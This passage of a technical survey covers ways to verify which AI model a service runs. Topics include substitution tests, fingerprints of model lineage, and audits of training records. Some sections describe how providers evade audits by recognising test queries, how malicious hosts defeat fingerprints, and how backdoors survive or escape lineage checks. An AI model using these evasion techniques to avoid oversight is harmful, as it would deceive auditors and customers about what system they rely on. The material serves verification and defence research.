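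A provider can weaken this test by using the substitute for only some requests. If the substitute handles a share s of them, the difference between the distributions is multiplied by s, and the squared discrepancy by s². In the example, a 20% share would reduce the squared discrepancy from 0.18 to 0.0072.

Cai and colleagues measured the effect by quantising models' weights to 8 bits and testing them with 25 prompts and completions of up to 50 tokens. For the smaller models, the test detected the quantised copy less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, the rate at which it would flag an honest service. It worked better for larger models, but detection also fell to about 5% when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised copy.

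### An audit of the other checks

Cai and colleagues also examined simpler ways to identify a model from its text. They quote the first two figures in the table's top row from earlier work on classifiers, and the rest are their own results.

| Check | Model from another family | Smaller model from the same family | 8-bit copy of the claimed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on sample answers | About 98% accuracy | About 80% accuracy | 49–52% accuracy, the same as guessing |
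| Asking the model what it is | Often reveals the family | Correct size in under 5% of cases | Correct precision in under 5% of cases |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Depends on the two models | 62.8% for the smaller Llama-3, 78.2% for the larger | Within 0.5 percentage points of the original |

Each check is most reliable against the crudest substitutions. Asking the model for its name is the easiest check to defeat, because a provider can instruct it to give another name. Benchmarks would reveal that an 8-billion-parameter model had replaced a 70-billion-parameter one, but a quantised copy can even score higher than the original. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B scored 33.2% and the original 29.6%.

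Comparing outputs exactly also fails in practice. Some services let the customer switch off random sampling, so that the model always outputs the most probable token. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries in this mode to several services that host Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and compared the outputs with those of their own copies. They never matched exactly. Differences in hardware and software slightly change the numbers a model computes, and once this changes one token, the rest of the answer can diverge.

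The most informative check uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. These can reveal a change in the weights even when the text is the same, but they also varied between graphics processors and between software packages running the same model. The customer needs a copy of the claimed model, which rules out closed models, and the provider has to disclose the log probabilities. In March 2025, seven of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed did so to some extent, but a provider could avoid the check by no longer disclosing them.

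### False alarms from honest changes of deployment

All of these comparisons assume that an honest provider runs the model in one known way. This is increasingly doubtful for services that sell coding agents, programs in which a language model reads, edits and runs code. The provider chooses the system prompt (standing instructions that the user may not see), the sampling settings and whether the model reasons at length before answering, and may change any of these without changing the model.

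*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six published methods for detecting model substitution on Qwen3.5-27B, run in nine configurations that an honest provider might use. Every method wrongly flagged the model in at least some configurations. Model Equality Testing and two other methods flagged it in every audit when the provider had turned reasoning off.

When Lu and colleagues compared the service with a single reference configuration, collecting more data increased false positives. In their measurements on three open models, the average false positive rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as they quadrupled the number of tasks. An honest service in a different configuration behaves differently from the reference, and a larger sample makes that difference easier to detect.

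Allowing a margin of error doesn't solve this either, because any margin wide enough to accept the honest configurations would also accept three models derived from Qwen3.5-27B. Three of the honest configurations differed from the reference by 4.6 to 13.5 standardised units, while the derived models, which included a 4-bit copy and one modified to stop refusing requests, differed by only 1.7 to 3.1.

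CertClaim instead treats the list of permitted configurations as part of the provider's claim. The auditor runs the claimed model in each of them beforehand, then compares the service with each one separately. Several kinds of evidence contribute, such as the order in which the agent inspects, edits and tests code, the number of calls it makes, and its answers to separate test queries. The auditor rejects the claim only if no single configuration is consistent with all the evidence:

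$$\max_{g\in G}\,p_g\le\alpha, \qquad p_g=\min\Big\{1,\,(1+E)\min\big(p_g^{\text{in}},p_g^{(1)},\ldots,p_g^{(E)}\big)\Big\}$$

G is the set of permitted configurations, p_g^in is the p-value from the agent's behaviour, the other E p-values come from the separate queries, and α is the accepted false positive rate. The factor 1 + E corrects for testing several kinds of evidence at once.

Suppose the auditor checks two permitted configurations against the agent's behaviour and one set of separate queries. The behaviour gives a p-value of 0.60 in the first configuration and 0.001 in the second, while the queries give 0.001 in the first and 0.40 in the second. Each kind of evidence looks acceptable in one configuration, but neither configuration accounts for both. The combined p-value is 0.002 in each, so the auditor rejects the claim.

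Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim on claims about eight models, with 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.992, and it detected 97.0% of substitutions at a false positive rate of 1%. None of the six earlier methods had an average AUROC above 0.77. CertClaim failed mainly on blended models. The researchers averaged the weights of Devstral, an open coding model, with those of its predecessor, and CertClaim missed many of these blends when the predecessor contributed a quarter or less.

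The false positive guarantee depends on the list being complete, so a provider that made an honest but unlisted change could still fail the audit. The limit of α = 5% is also high for a routine check, because few flags are correct when substitution is rare. Lu and colleagues counted a method as meeting that limit if its measured false positive rate was statistically compatible with 5%, and in one setting CertClaim wrongly flagged 7.1% of honest audits.

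The list also determines what counts as an alteration. In these experiments, official 8-bit copies were permitted and a 4-bit copy counted as a substitute, although both are compressed versions of the claimed model. A customer who won't accept 8-bit weights would need a different list.

### Services that show only an answer and a summary

Some services return only the answer and a short summary of the model's reasoning, without the full reasoning or log probabilities. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a hidden mark in that summary. The method, SUMMARK, needs the provider's cooperation before deployment but no access to the provider's systems afterwards.

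The auditor uses a secret key to assign each model its own list of tokens, covering about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on for each model that makes it favour the tokens on its list when it writes summaries. To check a summary s, the auditor counts the listed tokens and standardises the result:

$$Z_m(s)=\frac{C_m(s)-\mu_m(T)}{\sigma_m(T)}$$

C_m(s) is the number of tokens in the summary that are on model m's list. The mean μ_m and standard deviation σ_m come from earlier summaries for that model and depend on the length T. If all tokens were equally common, an unmarked summary of 200 tokens would contain about 60 from the list, while a marked one might contain 100.

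In tests on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the method detected between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average at a false positive rate of 1%, depending on the subject. The lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. The method was less reliable at detecting quantisation, and detected an 8-bit copy of the smallest model in only 4–45% of cases.

The mark also survives only some kinds of editing. Deleting words or reordering sentences made almost no difference, but translating the summary into another language and back reduced average detection to 79%. A substitute model trained on marked summaries passed as the claimed model 62.9% of the time in the worst case. The check applies only to the summary, so a provider could generate summaries with the claimed model and answers with a cheaper one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ruling this out requires other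 evidence.

### Providers that recognise test queries

A provider that can tell test queries from ordinary ones can defeat any check that relies on them by answering the test queries with the approved model and the rest with another. Standard benchmarks are easy to recognise because they are public. Optimised fingerprints can also stand out because they are improbable as text. Bai and colleagues' prompts had an average perplexity, a measure of this improbability, of about 5.6 million, compared with 20 for ordinary instructions. When they required the prompts to read more naturally, perplexity fell to 66, but the detection rate with five prompts fell to 93.4%.

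Fingerprint prompts can also stop working if they leak. Bai and colleagues gave half of their prompts to a simulated attacker, who trained an altered model to pass them. Single leaked prompts eventually detected nothing, while prompts the attacker had not seen lost only a little detection power. An owner can limit the damage by keeping some prompts in reserve and using each only once.

CertClaim uses separate test queries to detect the closest copies of Qwen3.5-27B, because they behave almost the same as the original when used as coding agents. Lu and colleagues found that when half of these queries were recognised and answered by the claimed model instead of the substitute, detection fell to 15% for the 4-bit copy and 10% for another close copy. More distant substitutes could still be detected from the agent's behaviour alone.

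Coding tasks can also reveal an audit. A simple text classifier trained on ten leaked audits recognised at least 99.6% of the audits that used artificial tasks, while misclassifying 1% of ordinary sessions as audits. When the auditor used real problems from the same software projects as ordinary customers, the classifier recognised at most 1.1% of audits, which is close to guessing.

### Evidence supplied by the provider

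Recognizing test prompts does not help a provider that must attach evidence to every answer, because the customer can choose which answers to check after receiving them. One form of evidence is an activation fingerprint, a short digest of the activations that the model computed while producing the answer. A verifier who has the approved weights runs the prompt and answer through the model, computes a new digest and compares it with the provider's. This takes one pass over the finished text, which is usually much faster than generating it token by token.

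An ordinary cryptographic hash would be useless for this purpose, since the smallest rounding difference between two machines would change it completely. TOPLOC (2025), which Lu and colleagues cite as an example of verifiable inference, uses locality-sensitive hashing, in which similar inputs produce similar digests. A textbook version of the idea projects the activation vector onto many random directions and records only whether each result is positive or negative. If the angle between two vectors is θ, in radians, each recorded bit differs with probability

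$$\frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

With 256 bits, if rounding rotated the vector by one degree, between one and two bits would change on average. If a different model rotated it by 30 degrees, about 43 would change. A threshold of ten bits would easily separate these two cases, but a lightly altered model could change fewer than ten bits and go undetected.

Such a digest ties the answer to particular weights far more directly than its wording does. It can confirm that the approved model processed the text, but not that this model chose the words. The verifier can partly address this by also checking that the approved model gives the words a plausible probability. The provider has to cooperate and the verifier needs the weights, so a customer of a closed model would have to rely on an auditor the developer trusts.

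Special hardware can remove the need for a second copy of the model. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that reports which program and data it has loaded and signs the report with a key held in the manufacturer's hardware. The report can include a hash of the weights, so a remote customer can compare hashes just as someone who had downloaded the file could. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on a graphics processor with and without this protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to begin each answer.

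The customer then has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider. Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust option against substitution, but the customer controls few of its requirements. The provider must install suitable hardware and offer the reports, and the software that runs the model must be open to inspection. The customer also needs an authentic hash to compare with the reported one. For a closed model, the developer would have to publish that authentic hash.

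## Fingerprints that show which model another descends from

A developer may suspect that a competitor has taken its model, trained it further and released it under another name. The further training would break the match with a tamper-sensitive fingerprint, so the developer needs a lineage fingerprint, which has to survive fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning (removing weights or whole units to make a model smaller) and merging (combining the weights of several models). It also has to be absent from models that other developers trained independently. These requirements conflict, because a fingerprint that still matches after larger changes is also more likely to match an unrelated model.

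A developer can plant a fingerprint before release, or look for one among the features that training happened to produce. Only the second approach works for models that are already public.

### Messages written into a network

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, wrote a string of bits into the weights of an image classifier. The owner picks one layer and averages its weights over the layer's filters, so that reordering the filters changes nothing. This gives a list of numbers w. The owner also draws a secret matrix X with one row for each bit of the message, and reads bit j as

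$$b_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji}w_i\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With weights of 0.2 and −0.1 and a row (1, 3), for example, the sum is −0.1 and the bit is 0. Moving the weights to 0.22 and −0.06 raises the sum to 0.04 and turns the bit into a 1. Uchida and colleagues found that editing a finished network in this way harmed its accuracy, so they wrote the message during training by adding a penalty to the usual error E₀:

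$$E(w)=E_0(w)-\lambda\sum_{j}\big(b_j\log y_j+(1-b_j)\log(1-y_j)\big),\qquad y_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i X_{ji}w_i}}$$

The penalty is small when every sum has the correct sign for its bit of the message. A large network has many settings of its weights that work about equally well, and the penalty steers training towards one that also carries the message. A classifier with a 256-bit message in 576 averaged weights had a test error of 7.97%, compared with 8.04% for one without. The message survived fine-tuning and remained complete after the researchers pruned 65% of the parameters. The rows of X contain random numbers, so each bit is spread over all the weights and depends little on any one of them.

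For a fixed network and a randomly drawn matrix, each bit is like a coin toss, so the chance that an unrelated network matches all 256 bits is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. This holds only if the owner chose the matrix and message beforehand, because someone who has already seen a network's weights can choose a matrix that reads any message out of it.

Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepSigns*, placed the message in the activations. They argue that a mark in the weights fails if somebody writes another mark over it, and that activations leave more room because they depend on the input as well as the weights. Their training adds two penalties. The first makes the activations of each class gather around a mean of their own:

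$$\lambda_1\Big(\|\mu_{y^*}-f(x)\|^2-\sum_{i\ne y^*}\|\mu_i-f(x)\|^2\Big)$$

Here f(x) is the vector of activations for input x at the chosen layer, y* is the correct class and μ_i is the mean for class i. The second penalty writes the message into the means of a few secretly chosen classes:

$$-\lambda_2\sum_{j,k}\big(b_{kj}\ln G_{kj}+(1-b_{kj})\ln(1-G_{kj})\big),\qquad G=\text{sigmoid}(\mu A)$$

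A is a secret random matrix, μ holds the chosen means, and b_kj is bit j of the message for chosen class k. To read the message, the owner runs a set of key inputs through the suspect model and averages the activations to estimate each mean. The owner then multiplies the estimates by A, applies the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and counts values of 0.5 or more as 1. Rouhani and colleagues, who tested only small image classifiers, report that the mark survived pruning, fine-tuning and overwriting. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) accepts their results as evidence of good robustness.

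### Secret questions and answers

Reading either kind of message requires the suspect model's weights or activations. An owner who can only send queries needs a mark that shows in the model's answers. In 2018, Yossi Adi and colleagues trained image classifiers to give prearranged labels to a secret set of images. Instructional Fingerprinting applies the same idea to language models by fine-tuning them to give fixed responses to secret queries. If a suspect model gives the expected response, the owner has evidence that it descends from the marked one.

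Such a mark is a backdoor with a harmless payload. The secret query is the trigger, and the prearranged response is the behaviour it switches on. *ZKROWNN* (2023) draws the same comparison, especially for marks that an owner reads by querying the model.

A backdoor scan may therefore flag a model because of its owner's fingerprint. BAIT, for instance, searches for any fixed response that a model completes with abnormal confidence, and a fingerprint response fits that description. The scan would correctly identify the mechanism, but the inspector would still have to find out the response's purpose, which the owner could explain only by revealing the secret. Conversely, Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints.

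Backdoor removal poses the opposite problem. Huang and colleagues' method does not distinguish an attacker's trigger from an owner's, so a cautious user who cleaned a downloaded model might also erase the evidence of where it came from. It is uncertain whether this would happen in practice, because designers try to make fingerprints survive further training, and the backdoors that Huang and colleagues erased had no such protection.

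### Singular values and eigenvalues of the weights

Comparing two models' weights often reveals descent, but someone can alter a model's weights without changing its answers. In a transformer, how much one token attends to another depends on the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, which the matrices W_Q and W_K produce. Doubling every weight in W_Q and halving every weight in W_K would change both matrices but leave the dot product the same.

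Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, look for quantities that such rearrangements leave alone. For each of a model's first eight layers, the inspector computes

$$X_\sigma=W_QW_K^{\top},\qquad X_\lambda=W_Q^{\top}W_K$$

Suppose that someone reorders the entries of the residual stream with a permutation matrix P and mixes the queries and keys with an invertible matrix C. The two products become

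$$PX_\sigma P^{\top}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C^{\top}X_\lambda (C^{\top})^{-1}$$

The first still has the same singular values and the second the same eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches the vectors whose direction it preserves). The inspector takes the 256 largest of each per layer, scales each list, as a vector, to length 1 and adds up the absolute differences between the two models. A total below 24 counts as evidence that one model descends from the other.

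SELF needs the weights of both models but no prompts, and it classifies two models as related if the distance between them is below 24. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B were at most 12.7 from the original, even after training on up to 700 billion more tokens. A heavily pruned version came closest to being missed, at 23.3. The nearest unrelated model, Mistral-7B, was 34.5 away. On LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven lineages, SELF classified 99.6% of comparisons correctly and recognised 97.9% of related models at a false positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold because it gave the best accuracy on LeafBench, which slightly inflates the result, but accuracy stayed above 99% for thresholds from 22 to 26.

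The researchers also trained copies of Llama-2-7B to move their fingerprints away from the original. The distance remained below 17 even when the copies had become very poor at predicting text. However, SELF missed a model that had been merged with only a small amount of TinyLlama.

### Similar representations

REEF, another method from 2025, compares activations. As Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, explain, the inspector runs 200 prompts through both models and records the activations of the last token at layer 18. The entries of the two models' vectors don't correspond, so comparing them one by one would be meaningless. REEF instead tests whether the two models treat the same prompts as similar to one another, using a statistic called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

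$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\;\text{HSIC}(L,L)}},\qquad \text{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

K contains the products of every pair of activation vectors from the first model, and L contains those from the second. The number of prompts is n, and H subtracts the averages. A score of 1 means the two patterns of similarity are the same. REEF treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated.

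Tang and colleagues found two reasons why unrelated models score above 0.5. One is statistical. Random vectors with very many entries are nearly at right angles to one another, so K and L both contain large numbers on the diagonal and comparatively small ones elsewhere. The two matrices then look alike whatever the vectors represent. For independent random vectors with d entries, the score is approximately

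$$\frac{d}{d+n}$$

With 8,192 entries and 200 prompts, this gives 0.976, the same value Tang and colleagues measured. A corrected estimator reduced it to 0.001.

The other reason, which would remain even with a perfect estimator, is that models that learn from similar text apparently come to represent it in similar ways. After the correction, seven separately developed language models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. Versions of the same models with random weights averaged only 0.46, so most of the similarity above that level came from training. One small Qwen3 model was even closer to a model from the earlier Qwen2.5 series (0.685) than to its own chat version (0.674).

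### The path through the layers

Tang and colleagues propose comparing how activations change from layer to layer. They call the sequence of changes a computational trajectory, and describe each step by three numbers:

$$\rho_\ell=\frac{\|h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\|}{\|h_\ell\|},\qquad \delta_\ell=\rho_\ell-\rho_{\ell-1},\qquad e_\ell=\|h_{\ell+1}-h_0\|$$

The first number, ρ, is the size of the layer's update relative to its input vector. The second is the difference between that relative size and the previous layer's, and the third, e, is the total distance travelled so far. If the first layer changes (3, 4) to (6, 8), the update has a length of 5, so ρ is 1 and e is 5. Swapping the two entries of every vector changes neither value, so the numbers can be used to compare models whose entries don't correspond.

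At each layer, the inspector subtracts the average activation over 200 private prompts, which removes whatever all prompts have in common. The similarity of two models is the average cosine similarity of the resulting activations at the same relative depth. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a match. The inspector needs the suspect's internal activations but not its training data.

Tang and colleagues tested six methods on seven model families, comparing 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5 for every method. Direct weight comparison covers fewer pairs because it can't handle the quantised models.

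| What the method compares | Average for related pairs | Average for unrelated pairs | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights directly (PCS) | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Products of weights that ignore reordering (ICS) | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 0% |
| Activations (REEF) | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 100% |
| Responses to chosen concepts (CREF) | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 97.9% |
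| Changes in attention (AttnDiff) | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 71.4% |
| Trajectories | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 0% |

Much of the failure of the three activation-based methods comes from a threshold set too low. Unrelated models scored lower than related ones on average, and a higher threshold would have correctly classified many unrelated models, though for REEF the two groups' scores overlapped.

The perfect result for trajectories is also weaker evidence than 672 independent comparisons would be. The models came from seven families, which form only 21 pairings, and models in one family tend to give similar scores. If only the 21 pairings count as independent tests, a result with no errors is compatible with a false positive rate of about 13%. Trajectories did survive modification well, with an average similarity of 0.9996 after fine-tuning, 0.91 after pruning, 0.88 after quantisation and 0.81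 after merging.

An attacker who knows the method can train a model to follow a different path. In tests on two models, this training pushed the similarity score towards −1, the lowest possible, on the attacker's own prompts, but the score stayed above 0.5 on the owner's private prompts. Stronger training of this kind mainly made the models worse at their ordinary tasks. The owner therefore has to keep the prompts secret.

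### Preferences between pairs of words

A competitor who offers a model only through an API gives the owner no weights or activations to compare. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, describe LLMPrint, a method for this situation. The owner picks 300 pairs of common words, such as "cat" and "dog", and computes for each pair a prompt that makes the original model waver between the two. The prompt consists of a request for a random word followed by 20 tokens that a search selects to minimise

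$$-\log\sigma(z^+-z^-)+\alpha\,|z^+-z^-|+\beta\max\Big(0,\;\log\sum_k e^{z_k}-z^+\Big)$$

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the model's scores for the two words, σ is the sigmoid function and the sum runs over all other tokens. The last term keeps other tokens from crowding out the pair. With the researchers' setting of α = 0.5, the first two terms are smallest when the two scores are equal, so the search looks for prompts on the boundary between the two answers.

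Tamper-sensitive fingerprints also use inputs near a boundary, but LLMPrint accepts that some preferences will flip, and relies on a descendant sharing more of them with the original than unrelated models do. The owner records which word the suspect prefers for each prompt, either from the probabilities that the API discloses or by sampling 100 answers. The suspect counts as a descendant if its share of matching preferences reaches

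$$\tau=\mu+1.64\,s$$

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of that share for 13 unrelated models.

The researchers tested five original models against 693 fine-tuned or quantised ones:

| Access to the suspect | Fine-tuned descendants recognised | Quantised descendants recognised | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 90–97% | 88–96% | 0.6% |
| Answers only | 87–96% | 81–98% | 1.5% |

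TRAP and LLMmap, two earlier query-based methods, did much worse than LLMPrint when Llama-3-8B was the original. TRAP wrongly matched at least half of the unrelated models. LLMmap recognised only a third of the quantised descendants and wrongly matched 56% of the unrelated quantised models. The descendants that LLMPrint missed had often lost general ability. For example, the missed descendants of Mistral-7B scored about 20 percentage points lower than the original on at least one standard benchmark. LLMPrint also recognised 64 of 70 merged models that contained Llama-3-8B.

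Some of the results are puzzling. Descendants disagreed with the original on 40% of the preferences on average, and unrelated models on 86%, although random answers would disagree on only half. If the 13 calibration models behaved like the other unrelated ones, a suspect that agreed on 27% of the preferences would count as a descendant. Taking 200 samples per prompt instead of 100 should make the readings more accurate, but it increased the false positive rate for fine-tuned models to 9.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement. The unrelated models in the main tests were all descendants of the other four originals, so they were less varied than their number suggests, as with trajectories.

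Building LLMPrint's fingerprint for Llama-3-8B took about 60 hours on one graphics processor. Checking a suspect model took 14 seconds with access to the model's probabilities and 28 minutes without it. But the fingerprint depends on secrecy. When the simulated attacker knew the prompts and word pairs and trained a descendant to reverse its preferences, LLMPrint identified none of the models tested. It identified 17% when the attacker knew the method and its settings but not the pairs, and 97% when the attacker knew only the general idea.

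### Fingerprints under a malicious host

Most tests of lineage fingerprints assume that whoever took the model modified it for ordinary reasons. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) examines a host that tries to avoid recognition. The host has the weights and controls every answer its customers see, while the owner can only send queries. The host knows how the fingerprinting method works but not the owner's secret choices, and it has no other model of equal quality to substitute for the stolen one.

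The researchers tested ten query-based fingerprints and measured how often a fingerprint query failed to identify the model. They traced the failures to four properties, and several fingerprints had more than one of these properties.

| Property that failed | Fingerprints affected | Queries that failed to identify the model |
|---|---|---|
| The owner looks for the exact memorised response | 7 of 10 | 94–100% |
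| The model is abnormally confident in that response | 5 of 10 | 100% |
| The queries don't read like natural text | 4 of 10 | 100% |
| A statistical pattern also appears in ordinary answers | Several, including DSWatermark | 65% for DSWatermark, which had no other listed weakness |

Eight of the ten fingerprints, including Instructional Fingerprinting, failed on every query. Nasery and colleagues report that the hosted models remained nearly as useful to ordinary customers, as measured by four benchmarks. An owner can make evasion harder by accepting any answer that contains the expected keyword. But the model is overconfident when it gives fingerprint responses, which distinguishes them from ordinary ones and largely removes this advantage. Overconfidence therefore exposes an owner's secret question-and-answer pairs in the same way that it exposes an attacker's backdoor.

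LLMPrint was not among the ten fingerprints. Its prompts come from the same kind of search that produces unnatural queries, and in Hu and colleagues' tests a filter for improbable text blocked 19% of them. The remaining prompts recognised descendants almost as well as the full set. The filter was set to let through 99.9% of ordinary exam questions, so a host willing to reject more of its customers' requests could block more of the prompts.

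The study also leaves out fingerprints that require the weights or activations. A host can't defeat these fingerprints by changing its model's answers, but it can refuse access to the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues expect SELF to be useful mainly in formal investigations, where a trusted third party temporarily receives both models.

### False matches and disputed origins

Fingerprint evidence helped expose copying in a public dispute in 2024. According to Nasery and colleagues, the released model Llama3-V was derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution. Outsiders compared the two models' answers, and the scrutiny eventually led to Llama3-V's withdrawal.

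A developer facing a similar accusation of copying could reply that independently trained models also resemble one another. Measurements of REEF support that defence. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, scored 0.774 even after the statistical correction. Under REEF's threshold of 0.5, an accuser could have presented that score as evidence of copying.

The accuser could cite Zhang and colleagues, who also tested REEF, comparing Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models. On questions from TruthfulQA, all seven scores were between 0.19 and 0.24, far below the threshold. Tang and colleagues used the same question set, layer and number of prompts, but every unrelated pair they tested scored above the threshold. The two groups compared different models, which may account for part of the gap, and each was promoting a rival method. When Zhang and colleagues switched to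 sentences from film reviews, their seven scores rose to between 0.59 and 0.68. So the same two models can look related or unrelated depending on which text the inspector chooses.

A dishonest accuser can exploit this dependence on inputs. Zhang and colleagues optimised the input tokens for one form of HuRef, the method behind the two weight comparisons in Tang and colleagues' table. This raised the similarity between Llama-2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95% without changing either model. For a fair comparison, the two sides would have to agree on the inputs beforehand or use a method that takes no inputs, such as SELF.

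Searching widely for a parent also produces false matches. If an inspector compares a new model with 200 unrelated ones and each comparison has a false positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false match is about 87%, assuming the errors are independent. A match from such a search is much weaker evidence than a match with a single model the inspector already had reason to suspect.

### Descent from a compromised model

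Lineage fingerprints are useful for security when somebody discovers that a widely used model is compromised. Some developers may not disclose that their models descend from it, but an inspector with access to the weights could use SELF to find those models. If the trigger is known, testing each descendant with it will show whether the backdoor still works. Knowing the lineage matters more when the trigger is unknown, for example when a developer learns that someone poisoned its pretraining data but not what the poison does. Every descendant would then deserve closer inspection, since later training may not have removed the backdoor.

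A model descended from a sound one can still be compromised. A lineage fingerprint has to be insensitive to later changes to the weights, so it can miss a backdoor planted by fine-tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the official chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and an "abliterated" version, modified to stop it refusing requests, both had a distance of 0.6330 from the original. The modification probably left the query and key matrices unchanged, so SELF could not detect it.

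A suspect model that doesn't match a compromised one isn't necessarily safe either, because a model can learn from another's outputs without inheriting its weights. FuseLLM-7B started from Llama-2-7B and also learned from the output probabilities of OpenLlama2-7B and MPT-7B. Its distance under SELF was 0.44 from Llama-2-7B, but 56.5 and 44.6 from the other two, far above the threshold for descent. If a compromised model's backdoor affected the outputs used in such training, the new model could learn the behaviour, but its weights would show no relation to the compromised model.

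## Checking the record of a training run

A lineage fingerprint can show which model another descends from, but not what data or settings produced it. To support a claim about the data or settings, a developer can provide a training transcript, which records both and includes the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). An inspector, here called the verifier, then repeats parts of the training and compares the results with the checkpoints. This is the most direct test of whether a developer trained a model as claimed, but the verifier needs access to the data, the checkpoints and hardware that can train the model.

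### Repeating parts of the run

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed a training record mainly to settle disputes over ownership. Someone who stole a finished model would have its final weights but no record of how training produced them. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of examples. The trainer saves the weights every k steps. For every step, the trainer also records which examples were in the batch, a cryptographic signature of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which scales each adjustment. With the signatures, the trainer can withhold a private dataset until the verifier asks for it, but can't substitute other examples later.

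The verifier first runs a standard statistical test on the initial weights, which should be random numbers from a known distribution. In the researchers' experiments, a network failed this test after an average of seven steps of training on CIFAR-10 and after a single step on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, so a trainer can't easily pass off an existing model as untrained. If the trainer openly started from an existing model, the verifier needs a record for that model as well.

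Next, the verifier loads a checkpoint W_t, carries out the recorded k steps and obtains new weights W′. The segment passes if

$$d(W'_{t+k},\,W_{t+k})\le\delta$$

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance. To save work, Jia and colleagues repeat only the segments with the largest changes in each pass through the data, since honest changes tend to be small.

### Why the verifier has to allow a tolerance

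Honestly repeating a training run rarely produces exactly the same weights, because computers round every result and the order of the additions affects the rounding. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, since 100.4 rounds down each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain why graphics processors add numbers in different orders. Different processor models have different numbers of computing units, so they divide the same calculation differently. Delays in fetching data from memory also affect which part finishes first. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), results can differ even on the same hardware if the low-level schedule changes, and the differences can accumulate over a training run.

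Jia and colleagues measured this accumulation on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the distance between the weights from the original and repeated runs as a share of the distance between two independently trained networks.

| What the verifier repeats | Distance from the original |
|---|---|
| A single step | 0.001 |
| The whole run, with settings that reduce randomness | 0.57 |
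| The whole run, with ordinary settings | 0.96 |

When a full training run was repeated from the same starting weights with the same batches, the new network ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated one would be. The verifier therefore has to check the run in short segments. The tolerance must be larger than the biggest error an honest run produces and smaller than the distance between independent networks. Saving the weights about once per pass through the data, which many developers do anyway, kept the error well below that distance.

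A tolerance also gives a dishonest trainer some room to cheat. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers found ways to produce false proofs of learning with little computation, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concludes that nobody can currently prove formally that such a check is robust. Later designs require the trainer to commit to the data and their order before training, or make training exactly repeatable so that no tolerance is needed.

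Srivastava and colleagues made training exactly repeatable by having the trainer and the auditor calculate with more digits than the final model needs and round after each intermediate operation. This removes most of the small differences between their results. If a result lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. With this method, three types of graphics processor produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

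When honest runs produce identical weights, the two sides can compare hashes instead of whole checkpoints. Each side combines its hashes in a tree, where each node is the hash of the two below it, so the top hash depends on every checkpoint. If the top hashes differ, the two sides work down the tree to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. This takes ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then needs to repeat only the training segment that ends at that checkpoint.

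The auditor still has to repeat the whole training run, and does so only when a client suspects the trainer. This works for a client whose model is visibly poor, but a client with a backdoored model may never have a reason to ask for an audit.

### How many segments to repeat

A verifier who repeats segments chosen at random can calculate the chance of catching a false record. Suppose that a run has N segments, that F of them are false, and that repeating a false segment always exposes it. The chance that r repetitions include at least one false segment is

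$$1-\binom{N-F}{r}\bigg/\binom{N}{r}$$

The table gives the number of repetitions needed for a 95% chance in a run of 1,000 segments.

| False segments | Segments to repeat |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 1 | 950 |

Spot checks work well against a trainer who skipped a large part of the training, but to catch a change confined to one or two segments, the verifier would have to repeat almost all of them. The trainer must not be able to predict which segments the verifier will choose, so a random choice is safer than a fixed rule such as repeating the segments with the largest changes.

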